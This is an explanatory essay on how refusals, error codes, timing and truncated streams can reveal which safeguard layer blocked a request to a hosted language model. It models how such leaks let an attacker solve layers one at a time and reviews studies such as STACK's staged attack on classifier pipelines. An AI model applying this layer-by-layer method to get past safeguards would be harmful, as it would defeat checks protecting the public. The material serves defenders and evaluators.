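# How blocked requests reveal which AI safeguard fired, and how to limit what they reveal

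## Layered safeguards and what a blocked request can reveal

Companies that offer large language models over the internet add software around the model that is meant to stop it from giving harmful help, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. A safeguard is any mechanism with that purpose, whether inside the model or around it. When a request and its answer must pass several safeguards in sequence, each one is called a layer. The model and all the layers around it form a pipeline. If a request fails at some layer, the user gets a refusal, an error or an answer that breaks off partway.

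When a request is blocked, the wording of the response, an error code, the delay before it arrives or the point at which the text stops may let the user work out which layer blocked it. For most people, this is little more than a hint about what went wrong. Someone who wants a harmful answer can use it to work on one layer at a time, instead of searching blindly for a request that passes every layer at once. Developers can limit what responses reveal, but the measures use computing time, slow the system down or make responses less clear for honest users.

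### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a hosted model how a component of snake venom lowers blood pressure.

The first layer checks the sender. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the security vendor Neural Trust, places checks on identity, session and request rate ahead of the model. An account check can also use the account's earlier requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue for a stated period, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user of another developer's product, after which every GPT-5 request from that person returns an "identifier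 blocked" error, whatever the request contains.

The next safeguard is the input classifier, a separate model that judges the request and can block it. A flag is the classifier's internal verdict that a request is harmful, whether or not the user is told. The classifier usually takes in more than the typed sentence. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company's checks cover everything the main model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never wrote can cause a block. A flagged request may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes passing flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Toxicology is among the subjects that still trigger this switch, so the student might well get an answer from Opus 5, with a notice attached.

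If the input classifier lets the question through, the main model reads it with the rest of the conversation. Because of its training, the model may write a refusal itself, which is called a model refusal. It may also give a partial answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 safe completions* presents a training method that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits, rather than a simple choice between answering and refusing. A cautious partial answer can therefore also result from a safeguard, even though it doesn't look like a block.

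The output classifier then judges the answer. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, give a compact definition of a pipeline with both classifiers. Write $q$ for the request and $m(q)$ for the model's answer. The input classifier gives the request a score $f_q(q)$ between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives the answer a score $f_r(m(q))$. The user receives $m(q)$ only if

$$f_q(q) < t_q \quad\text{and}\quad f_r(m(q)) < t_r,$$

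where $t_q$ and $t_r$ are thresholds that the developer sets. Otherwise the pipeline returns a rejection, for example an empty string. Some systems use a classifier that reads request and answer together.

Commercial services complicate this because they usually stream the answer, sending it piece by piece as the model writes it. A block can then arrive before any text or in the middle of a sentence, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text. OpenAI may instead delay the stream for a suspect user until extra checks finish, and if the checks fail, no text appears.

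Some review happens after the conversation. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* pairs real-time classifiers with offline classification, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside model refusals and system-level classifiers. Offline review can cover a long history at once, but it can't withdraw an answer the user already has. It takes effect later, through the account check. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* provides for temporary loss of access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict one person after human review and warnings.

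Account history can also change how the other layers behave. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. The same request may therefore be refused from one account and answered from another, so a tester with a fresh account may not see what a suspected attacker sees.

### Why developers stack layers

The usual argument for layered safeguards is the "Swiss cheese model". *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) explains that every slice has holes, but if the holes sit in different places, nothing passes through the whole stack. Anthropic gives the same rationale for its own four-layer plan, in which each layer should catch misuse that got past the ones before it.

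All of this depends on the holes sitting in different places. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the condition down. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of harmful requests that get past each of two layers, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two failures. If both layers judge the same input, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

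Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the correlation $\rho$ is 0 and only 1% of harmful requests get past both. At $\rho = 0.5$, 5.5% do. The second layer still lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, but it helps much less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, fail independently. They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of 100 harmful test requests got through. Because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence, they also ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. They could not detect a difference between that correlation and the correlation for any pair of safeguards. The safeguards therefore did not fail independently, but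 much of the overlap came from the requests rather than from similarities between the safeguards. Larger, current models may behave differently.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors with a newer model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, and no adaptive attacker. Karne varied the wording of 647 harmful requests while keeping the intent fixed, and set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by factors of 1.1 to 6.4. Catching a request that the model would have refused anyway adds no protection. Combining monitors barely helped. When Karne held each pair to the same 1% false-alarm rate, no pair that blocked on either monitor's flag beat the best single monitor.

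Stacking safeguards can still help, but the two results mean that a developer cannot infer a pipeline's strength from the number of its layers or from how different the layers look on a diagram.

### Layer identity and levels of access

Layer identity means which layer blocked a given request. Layer-specific feedback is anything a user can observe that helps them infer this, even if it is not conclusive. For example, a delay counts if it raises a user's confidence that a particular layer blocked the request from one in three to four in five.

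An API, the interface through which a developer's program sends requests to a model, can deliberately reveal which safeguard blocked a request. In Anthropic's API, a classifier block and a model refusal share the stop reason "refusal", but a separate category field identifies which classifier acted, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. A deployment can also reveal this through a side channel, an unintended source of information such as response time. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues found that the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query, while for GPT-5 an outsider could infer it from side channels over successive queries.

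The same paper distinguishes three levels of access by how far an attacker can take the pipeline apart.

- **Separable access** lets the attacker query each layer alone. A forum operator who sends a comment to OpenAI's free Moderation API, which OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends to developers, is querying a classifier with no chatbot behind it. Full separable access to a real pipeline is implausible, because somebody who could query the bare model would have no classifiers left to defeat. Access to a classifier that resembles the one in the pipeline is a more realistic worry.
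- **Semi-separable access** means that every request must go through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can tell which layer blocked it. The maker of a biology quiz app has this access when a harmless question comes back with the category "bio", which points to a biology classifier.
- **Inseparable access** shows only the overall result. The student would have it if every block produced the same sentence after the same wait, leaving no way to tell a nervous classifier from a reluctant model.

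With semi-separable access, an attacker can solve one layer at a time, keeping each solution while working on the next. Inseparable access forces the attacker to search for a single request that passes every layer, which generally takes many more attempts. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that developers can fully achieve inseparability, and they cite the timing attacks that researchers have carried out on encryption software.

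Real systems can also fall between these levels. A service might announce account blocks and make input classifier blocks look like model refusals, but still reveal the output classifier by cutting off a response mid-sentence. An assessor should therefore identify which pairs of layers a user can tell apart rather than give the whole system one label.

### How an early block hides the later layers

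Many pipelines stop as soon as one check blocks a request. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this *early rejection* and describes a design that runs input, model and output checks in that order. Early rejection avoids generating an answer that nobody will receive. It also limits what a block can reveal, even to a user who can tell which layer acted, as the table shows.

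| Where the request stopped | Input classifier | Model | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Input classifier | flagged | unknown | unknown |
| Model refusal | passed | refused | unknown |
| Output classifier | passed | answered | flagged |
| Nowhere | passed | answered | passed |

A late block reveals more than an early one because it confirms that every earlier layer let the request through. An early block hides whether the model would have answered and whether the output classifier would have caught the answer. McKenzie and colleagues count this among the main difficulties for an attacker with semi-separable access, who has to get past the layers in order. Excluding the account check, three layers that each pass or block a request can produce eight combinations of results. An attacker with separable access can distinguish all eight, while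 one with semi-separable access can distinguish only four outcomes and one with inseparable access only two.

The masking also affects the developer. If the input classifier stops a request before the model runs, the developer cannot tell from the logs whether the classifier prevented harm or blocked a request the model would have refused anyway. Karne avoided this problem by sampling the model's answers with no monitor in front of it.

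Testing each layer alone does not fully show how the layers behave together, since an early layer may alter the text that later layers receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a false refusal rate of 60% from safeguards measured one at a time, but the assembled stack's actual rate was 83%.

### Who sends the requests, and what they can observe

The attacker may be a person at a keyboard, a script, or another AI model. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues include automated probing, coordinated bots and malicious users with valid accounts among the adversaries a deployment should expect. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two kinds of attack, one of which used a language model to revise its own attempts. Different attackers can detect different leaks. A person notices a change of tone but will rarely time a hundred responses. A script can time them easily, and a language model connected to a script can detect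 both tone and timing.

From here on, we assume the attacker sees only what an ordinary customer can see: the text of every response, any error codes and structured fields, the timing, the point where a stream breaks off, the bill, and notices about the account. The attacker can also read public documentation and may open more than one account. OpenAI asks its business customers to guard against blocked users opening additional accounts. The attacker cannot see the classifiers' scores or thresholds, the model's weights, or the provider's logs.

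### What to tell a blocked user

Informative refusals help honest users. If the response names a category, an application can retry on another model, and a researcher can see which verification programme to apply to. OpenAI asks people who believe a block was a mistake to send support the exact safety message and the request ID, which helps only if the message is specific. Many honest users can be affected. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and when it refined the classifier in August 2026, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its own testing.

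An attacker reads the same category and learns which layer to work on next, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend making classifier blocks and model refusals look alike. The developer has to decide in advance what the response will say, usually without knowing who will receive it, so anything withheld from an attacker is also withheld from the student. Anthropic still shows the categories, but in three where it measures few false positives, it charges for requests blocked before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

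## Estimating how much a leak shortens an attacker's search

Whether a refusal should name its category to the pharmacology student depends partly on how many attempts the same information would save an attacker. A simple model gives a first estimate by treating each attempt as a random draw with a fixed chance of getting past each layer. Real attackers don't search like that, but the model shows which features of a pipeline make a leak useful to them.

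### Joint search and layer-by-layer search

An attacker wants an answer to one particular harmful question from a pipeline with three layers: an input classifier, a model trained to refuse and an output classifier. A random attempt gets past these layers with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, respectively. If the layers fail independently, so that getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past another, an attempt passes all three with probability $P = p_1p_2p_3$.

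An attacker with inseparable access has to run a joint search, which means trying requests until one passes every layer. Let $E$ be the average number of attempts this takes. The attacker always makes at least one attempt. With probability $1-P$ it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with nothing to keep. So $E = 1 + (1-P)E$, which gives

$$E_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{p_1p_2p_3}.$$

An attacker with semi-separable access can run a layer-by-layer search instead. They first look for anything that gets past the input classifier, which takes $1/p_1$ attempts on average. They keep what worked and vary the rest of the request until the model answers, then keep that too and work on the output classifier. The costs now add up instead of multiplying:

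$$E_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \frac{1}{p_3}.$$

If each layer lets through 1% of attempts, a joint search takes 1,000,000 attempts on average and a layer-by-layer search takes 300. (Strictly it takes 298, because the attempt that first passes one layer also gets a try at the next.)

The saving depends on how the protection is spread across the layers.

| Chance of passing each layer | Joint search | Layer by layer | Joint ÷ layer by layer |
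|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 3,333 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 10,020 | 100 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |

The top two pipelines are equally hard to beat by joint search, but a leak weakens the one with three equal layers far more. In the uneven pipeline, the strong layer alone still takes the attacker 10,000 attempts, and the two weak ones add only 20. A leak makes little difference to the bottom pipeline because it offers almost no protection even without one.

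A leak can also change which improvement a developer should choose. Suppose a developer with three layers at 0.01 can either add a fourth layer of the same strength or make one existing layer ten times stricter. Against a joint search, the fourth layer is better because it multiplies the number of attempts needed by 100, while the stricter layer multiplies it by 10. But the stricter layer is better against a layer-by-layer search, raising the number from 300 to 1,200, compared with 400 for the fourth layer.

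These figures are averages, and some attackers will succeed sooner. With a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, about 1% of attackers would succeed within 10,000 attempts. The gap still matters a lot if the provider limits queries, since a cap of 1,000 attempts would stop 99.9% of these joint searches but hardly any of the layer-by-layer ones.

### The same arithmetic in Wi-Fi PINs and passwords

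Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 2007 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, introduced Wi-Fi Protected Setup to simplify connecting devices to a home router. One of its methods requires only an eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum that anyone can compute from the other seven, which leaves 10 million possible PINs.

*Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* (Viehböck, 2011) showed that an attacker doesn't have to try every PIN. The router checks the PIN in two halves and sends the same kind of failure message whichever half is wrong, but it sends the message at an earlier step of the exchange if the first half is wrong. An attacker can therefore find the first four digits in at most 10,000 guesses. The second half has only three unknown digits, so it takes at most 1,000 more, for a maximum of 11,000.

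CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), a public security warning, gives the same total. Both documents compare it with 100 million, the number of eight-digit strings. But an attacker who knows about the checksum would have to try at most 10 million, so the leak shortens the search by a factor of about 900.

Viehböck timed attempts on several routers and took 1.3 seconds as typical. At that rate, on a router that never locks out a guesser, 11,000 guesses take less than four hours and ten million take about 150 days. A lockout slows the search even with the leak in place. Viehböck calculated that an hour's pause after every five failures would extend the four hours to as much as 92 days.

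An attacker could tell which check had failed on these routers from the step at which the error message arrived, even though the wording was always the same. The flaw was in the specification, so a manufacturer could not fix it by rewriting an error message. The CERT Coordination Center knew of no practical solution and suggested that owners turn off the PIN feature.

*Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes an older case in which an attacker could guess a secret in even smaller pieces. A user of the Tenex operating system could find a password one character at a time, because Tenex compared the guess with the real password character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. The user could place the guess in memory so that its first character sat at the end of one page (a fixed-size block of memory) and the next page did not exist. Tenex then reported a bad password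 if the first character was wrong, but a missing page if it was right, because it had tried to read the second character.

Each character had 128 possible values, so guessing a password of $n$ characters took about $64n$ tries on average with the leak, compared with $128^n/2$ without it. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of roughly 36 million billion. The designers had added a three-second delay after every wrong password to slow guessing down, but with the leak, the delays for an eight-character password added up to less than half an hour on average.

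Saltzer (1975), in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, describes a similar attack on an unnamed time-sharing system, but this attacker didn't need a special error report. The attacker placed the guess across two pages and waited until the system had moved both out of fast memory. After a failed guess, the attacker timed a read from the second page. A fast read meant that the password check had already fetched that page, so the first character was right. One bit from this side channel was enough to let the attacker keep a partial solution.

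### Leaks that separate only some of the layers

A pipeline may only partly reveal which layer fired. Suppose again that each layer lets through 1% of attempts, and that input classifier blocks and model refusals look the same while output classifier blocks stand out. The attacker has to solve the first two layers jointly, which takes $1/(p_1p_2) = 10{,}000$ attempts, and can then work on the output classifier alone for another 100. The total is 10,100, and it would be the same if only the input classifier's blocks stood out. This partial leak makes the search about 34 times longer than a full leak would, but still about 99 times shorter than a joint search of all three layers.

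Which blocks look alike matters as much as how many do. Suppose a service uses one standard message for both its input and output classifiers, while the model writes refusals in its own words. A model refusal shows that the request passed the input classifier. If the attacker keeps whatever got the request past that classifier and then receives the standard message, it must be from the output classifier. The search takes about 300 attempts, the same as with no concealment. The shared message gives some protection only if the attacker's changes sometimes break the earlier solution, because the message could then come from either classifier.

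Even an unreliable leak can be useful. Suppose response times are so noisy that an attacker has to send every request five times to tell which layer blocked it. The layer-by-layer search then takes 1,500 attempts instead of 300, still far fewer than a million. Noise protects a pipeline well only if averaging over repeated requests fails to remove it, or if the repetition itself leads to action against the attacker.

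### When a later solution undoes an earlier one

The first half of a Wi-Fi PIN stays correct whatever the attacker tries in the second half, but with a language model, a change to the prompt that gets past the output classifier may make the input classifier flag the prompt again.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the value of keeping partial work with a story about two watchmakers. Both build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. One builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Simon estimates that if there is a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives a figure closer to 2,000.

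A joint search resembles the second watchmaker's method, since a failed attempt leaves nothing to build on. Layer-by-layer search resembles the first, provided the solved parts are stable. To allow for solutions that aren't, let $s$ be the chance that a change made for a later layer leaves any one earlier solution intact. An attempt at layer 2 now succeeds with probability $p_2s$, because it has to pass layer 2 and still pass layer 1. At layer 3 there are two earlier solutions to preserve, so the probability is $p_3s^2$. The average cost becomes

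$$E_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2s} + \frac{1}{p_3s^2}.$$

With every $p$ at 0.01 and $s$ at one half, the attacker needs 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 attempts.

| Chance $s$ that an earlier solution survives | Layer-by-layer attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 11,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,010,100 |

The leak helps the attacker unless interference is severe. Even if nine changes in ten break an earlier solution, the attacker still does about 90 times better than with a joint search. At $s = 0.01$, a changed request is no more likely to pass the earlier layers than a fresh one, so the attacker would do slightly better to search jointly from the start.

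Unlike the watchmaker, attackers can save a copy of every request that got past a layer. If a later edit makes the request fail at that layer, the attacker loses one attempt and goes back to the saved version.

A saved request may still get a different response the second time. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 requests with the model set to always pick its most likely next word, which should make answers repeatable, but 6.3% of the responses differed. Commercial services usually add some randomness to the model's choice of words, so the same request may be refused once and answered the next time.

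To estimate $s$ for a pipeline, an assessor can take requests that pass the input classifier, change them to get past a later layer, and count how many still pass the input classifier. The result depends on the kind of changes the testers make, so it applies to the pipeline only under that kind of attack.

### When layers fail on the same attempts

The joint search looks so long because the estimate assumes the layers are independent. If two layers tend to let through the same attempts, a request that passes one has a good chance of passing the other, so the joint search is shorter. The correlation formula for stacked layers gives the share of attempts that pass both, and the average number of attempts a joint search takes is one divided by that share.

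If two layers each let through 10% of attempts and fail independently, a joint search takes 100 attempts on average. At a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, 5.5% of attempts pass both layers, so the search takes about 18 attempts.

The simple sum for a layer-by-layer search, 10 + 10 = 20, is now more attempts than the joint search needs. Extra information can't make the attacker's search longer, so the sum is too high. It leaves out the small correction mentioned earlier, that the attempt that first gets past layer 1 is also tried against layer 2. Because the layers are correlated, that attempt often gets past layer 2 as well, 55% of the time at $\rho = 0.5$. The attacker therefore needs 10 attempts for layer 1 and, in the other 45% of cases, 10 more for layer 2, for an average of 14.5.

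| Correlation $\rho$ | Joint search | Layer by layer | Attempts saved by the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 19 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 14.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

So a leak matters most when the safeguards fail independently, which is also when stacking them helps most. If they share weaknesses, hiding which one fired protects very little, and the developer would do better to replace one of them.

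Correlation between layers matters more when the layers are stricter. When $p$ is small and equal for both layers, the share of attempts that pass both is close to $p^2 + \rho p$, so the correlation term is the larger one when $\rho$ exceeds $p$. If two layers each have a $p$ of 0.01 and are independent, a joint search takes 10,000 attempts. A correlation of 0.01 cuts that to about 5,000, and a correlation of 0.1 cuts it to about 900. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero would take tens of thousands of test attempts.

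Correlations between layers of unequal strength are easy to misread. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that $\rho$ can reach 1 only if both layers let through the same share of attempts. If one lets through 10% and the other 1%, the highest possible value is about 0.3. At that value, everything that passes the stricter layer also passes the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds nothing even though the correlation looks modest.

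A correlation measured across harmful questions of differing difficulty can also mislead. Suppose two layers each let through 50% of attempts on the easy half of a test set and 1% on the hard half, and fail independently on any single question. Pooled over the whole set, each layer lets through 25.5% of attempts and 12.5% pass both, a correlation of about 0.3. With these pooled figures, a joint search takes 8 attempts and the simple sum for a layer-by-layer search is also about 8, so the leak seems harmless.

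That is correct for the easy questions, because both searches take about 4 attempts. For the hard ones, a joint search takes 10,000 attempts and a layer-by-layer search takes 200. The pooled correlation does not show this reduction, which occurs on the questions that the safeguards protect well.

This problem is likely to arise in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated that differences between harmful test requests accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack on Vicuna-7B succeeded, and for about half on Llama-2-7b-chat, an old model that refuses more readily. To measure how much a leak helps an attacker, an assessor should therefore choose one harmful question, make many attempts at it, and calculate the correlation across those attempts. The assessor should then do the same for other questions, keeping each question's results separate.

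### Where the model breaks down

Attackers start with requests that worked before and revise them according to the responses they get, rather than drawing requests at random. The chance of success on the next attempt therefore depends on the attempts before it, and no fixed $p$ describes the whole search. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack, for example, each run against a safeguard began with requests that the attack had already refined against the unprotected model.

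Learning of this kind can make a leak shorten the search by more or less than the formulas imply. A message that names a category gives the attacker a hint about what to change as well as where the request failed, so each later attempt may be better than a random variation. But a pipeline that hides layer identity may still give gradual feedback. For example, if the model gives cautious partial answers, an attacker can see whether a revision made the answer more complete. A joint search with such feedback may take far fewer than a million attempts, in which case a leak would save fewer attempts.

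Pass rates also depend on the attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, the main attack succeeded 3% of the time against the strongest of the seven safeguards, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. A different attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard, with about one thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who put the main attack's results into the formulas would have overestimated how long the other attacker needs.

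Both percentages are attack success rates, which give the share of harmful test requests for which the attack worked within some number of attempts. Neither is a value of $p$, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts would correspond to a $p$ of about 0.7%. Using 50% as $p$ in the formulas would give an average search length of two attempts instead of about 145.

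Solving one layer and then the next also assumes that each solution can be separated from the rest of the request. The two halves of a PIN are separate by design, but a request to a language model is a single text that the input classifier and the model both process in full. The attacker can influence the output classifier only through the answer this text produces. Whatever gets the request past one layer may rule out a useful answer, and the attacker then has to start again. This is worse for the attacker than interference, where enough further attempts will eventually find a change that preserves the earlier solution.

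For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that far fewer requests may pass every layer than tests of each layer suggest. But when they left out the strongest safeguard and attacked the other six as one pipeline, the attack succeeded on 57% of the test requests, more than the 47% predicted from the separate tests.

Some of these problems disappear if the developer switches off early rejection and records every layer's verdict on the same set of attempts. The developer can then measure the model's pass rate on only the attempts that got past the input classifier, and the output classifier's pass rate on only those that got past both the input classifier and the model. Multiplying the three layers' pass rates gives the true share of attempts that pass the pipeline, even if the layers are correlated. This works for three or more layers, where the correlations between pairs of layers are not enough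 to determine the result.

The length of a joint search is hard to measure because so few attempts pass every layer. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 random attempts at one harmful question and each layer lets through 1%. About 100 attempts get past each layer, enough to estimate the three separate rates and the 300 attempts a layer-by-layer search takes. But only about one attempt gets past both the input classifier and the model, and probably none passes all three layers. With no successes in 10,000, the tester can be 95% confident only that a joint search takes more than about 3,300 attempts on average. The figure of a million comes from multiplying the separate rates, so it depends on the assumption that the layers are independent. A careful assessment would therefore report the length of a layer-by-layer search as a measurement and the length of a joint search as a range, here from about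 3,300 attempts to a million.

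## Judging the experiments on layered AI safeguards

According to the formulas, a joint search of three strict layers could take a few thousand attempts or a million, so only experiments can show how much a leak helps a real attacker. Two studies come closest to measuring this. One attacked a complete pipeline under different levels of access, and the other tested whether results for single safeguards predict how a stack performs. Neither changed what the attacker could see about the blocking layer while holding everything else fixed.

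### One pipeline and three attacks

*STACK* comes from researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. McKenzie and colleagues released it in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and published it in the proceedings of the AAAI conference that March. They built a pipeline from models that anyone can download. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, answered the requests. Gemma 2, a smaller model, classified both inputs and outputs. The researchers did not train it further, but gave it a few examples in a prompt and asked whether a text was harmful.

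Stricter classifiers block more attacks but also more benign requests, so a fair comparison between pipelines has to hold one of those rates constant. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused at most 15% of a set of benign requests. They consider this rate impractically high for most applications, which means the test favoured the defender. But the set included requests that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

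The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set of weapons questions with no plausible innocent use. An attack counted as successful only if a separate judge model gave the answer top marks for being both convincing and specific.

Three standard attacks succeeded on 62% to 100% of these requests when Qwen3-14B had no classifiers around it, and on none of them with the Gemma 2 classifiers in place. But the Gemma 2 pipeline was unusually strong. The most effective of the three attacks overall, which succeeded 99% of the time without classifiers, still succeeded 77% and 84% of the time against pipelines built on two versions of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier.

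McKenzie and colleagues then tried an attack designed for layered safeguards. It succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each request. A version developed on a substitute pipeline that the attacker fully controlled succeeded 33% of the time against the real pipeline.

| | Best standard attack | Layer identity visible | Prepared on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
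| Success on ClearHarm | 0% | 71% | 33% |
| Adapted to the classifiers | no | yes | yes |
| Feedback during preparation | none | which layer of the target blocked | scores from the substitute's classifiers |
| Computing for preparation | no search | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |
| Choice of the final version | no choice | best of four on the whole target | checks on the target's individual components |

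After McKenzie and colleagues reported vulnerabilities in the two deployed systems that revealed the blocking layer, both developers patched some of them.

### Why the differences do not measure the leak

In their July 2025 summary, McKenzie and colleagues call information about the blocking layer "critical" to the 71% result. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The standard attack did not adapt to the classifiers, so identifying the layer that blocked a request would not have helped it. The jump from 0% to 71% therefore combines the effect of adapting with the effect of the leak. An adaptive attack using only the overall result might have produced much of the same increase. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which requires only feedback on whether a classifier flagged its input.

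The 71% is also the best of four candidates. If the success rates of such candidates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of four will on average be about 15 points above the mean. This selection is realistic, because a real attacker can also try four and keep the best. But a fair comparison would use the same number of candidates on each side and retest the winner on new requests, since part of its lead may be luck. Luck alone does not explain the attack's success, though. When McKenzie and colleagues changed the answering model or the set of harmful requests, it still succeeded more than 30% of the time in the worst case.

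The gap between 71% and 33% looks more like a measure of the leak, because the second attacker was supposed to see only the target's overall result. However, that attacker also used a different method and about one thirtieth of the computing (roughly \$30 instead of \$1,000). To save time, McKenzie and colleagues also picked the final version of the attack by checking candidates on individual components of the target, which an attacker who sees only the overall result could not do. More computing might have raised the 33%, and losing the component checks might have lowered it, so the leak could account for more than 38 points or much less. The study did not include an attack that searches the real pipeline directly and sees only whether each request succeeded.

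The results still support two conclusions. A pipeline with a 0% attack success rate against standard attacks may do badly against one designed for it, and hiding which layer blocked a request does not make a pipeline safe if an attacker can practise on something similar. Yang and colleagues (2025) have studied guardrail identification, or working out from outside which safeguard a service uses. An attacker who could do this would know what to practise on. The 33% success rate may not carry over to every service, though. McKenzie and colleagues expect their attack, which was trained on a substitute, to fail against an output classifier that reads the answer while the model is still writing it.

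The results also give some evidence of how often a later solution undoes an earlier one. The staged attack did worse than the standard attack against the bare model because the parts aimed at the classifiers sometimes made the answer less helpful or relevant. The best candidate did almost as well against the full pipeline as against the bare model, so the classifiers caused few of its remaining failures. The four candidates also differed in overall success, even though their parts had all worked separately. Such interference makes a layer-by-layer search longer than the simple sum suggests, but the reported results aren't enough to estimate $s$.

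### Three ways for safeguards to fail together

Researchers normally evaluate each safeguard alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether a developer can combine those separate results to estimate how a whole pipeline performs, using seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. Two were filters for unusual text, and two were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The other three were a separate guard model, an added instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of a request and takes a vote.

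Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three different things. Suppose an attacker wants the answer to one forbidden question from a service with safeguards A and B. When each safeguard is tested alone, the attacker finds that request X gets the answer past A and request Y gets it past B. Both safeguards have failed on the same question. But if B blocks X and A blocks Y, they have not failed on the same request. The service itself fails only if the attacker can find some request Z that passes both.

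The correlation formula for stacked layers applies only to failures on the same request, but attacking each safeguard separately measures failures on the same question. Only an attack on the assembled pipeline measures what its developer will face.

On the same-question measure, no pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from the 0.62 between runs against the unprotected model. Five of the 21 pairs had higher correlations, by at most 0.026. The 0.62 is an average of three values between 0.56 and 0.66, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1. A developer shouldn't read it as evidence that no two safeguards share a weakness.

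To measure failures on the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 adversarial requests. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything, so the user would have received the model's own answer all 800 times. That correlation could be mistaken for a severe shared weakness. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the better of the two probes blocked 514 of the 800 requests, but the attack's successes and failures were nearly the same as with no safeguard. Most of the requests the probe blocked would have failed anyway, as with the monitors that Karne tested.

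As we saw, the six safeguards together let through 57% of the test requests, compared with the 47% predicted from testing each one separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards as small pipelines. Each pair let through 7 to 9 points more than predicted, and none let through fewer requests than its stronger safeguard did alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

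Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between safeguards, but luck in the separate runs could produce much of the gap for the pairs. Their prediction counts a question as lost only if the attack succeeded in every separate run. Consider two safeguards that do nothing. Each run succeeds on 74% of the questions, the rate for the unprotected model, and two runs correlate at 0.62. Both therefore succeed on only

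$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

of the questions. The prediction for the pipeline is 67%, but an attacker who runs the attack on it once will succeed on 74%. This 7-point gap is about the size of the ones observed, and most of the safeguards in those pairs did very little against this attack. Either way the prediction flatters the pipeline, and attacking the assembled pipeline avoids the problem.

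### The same safeguard against a different attacker

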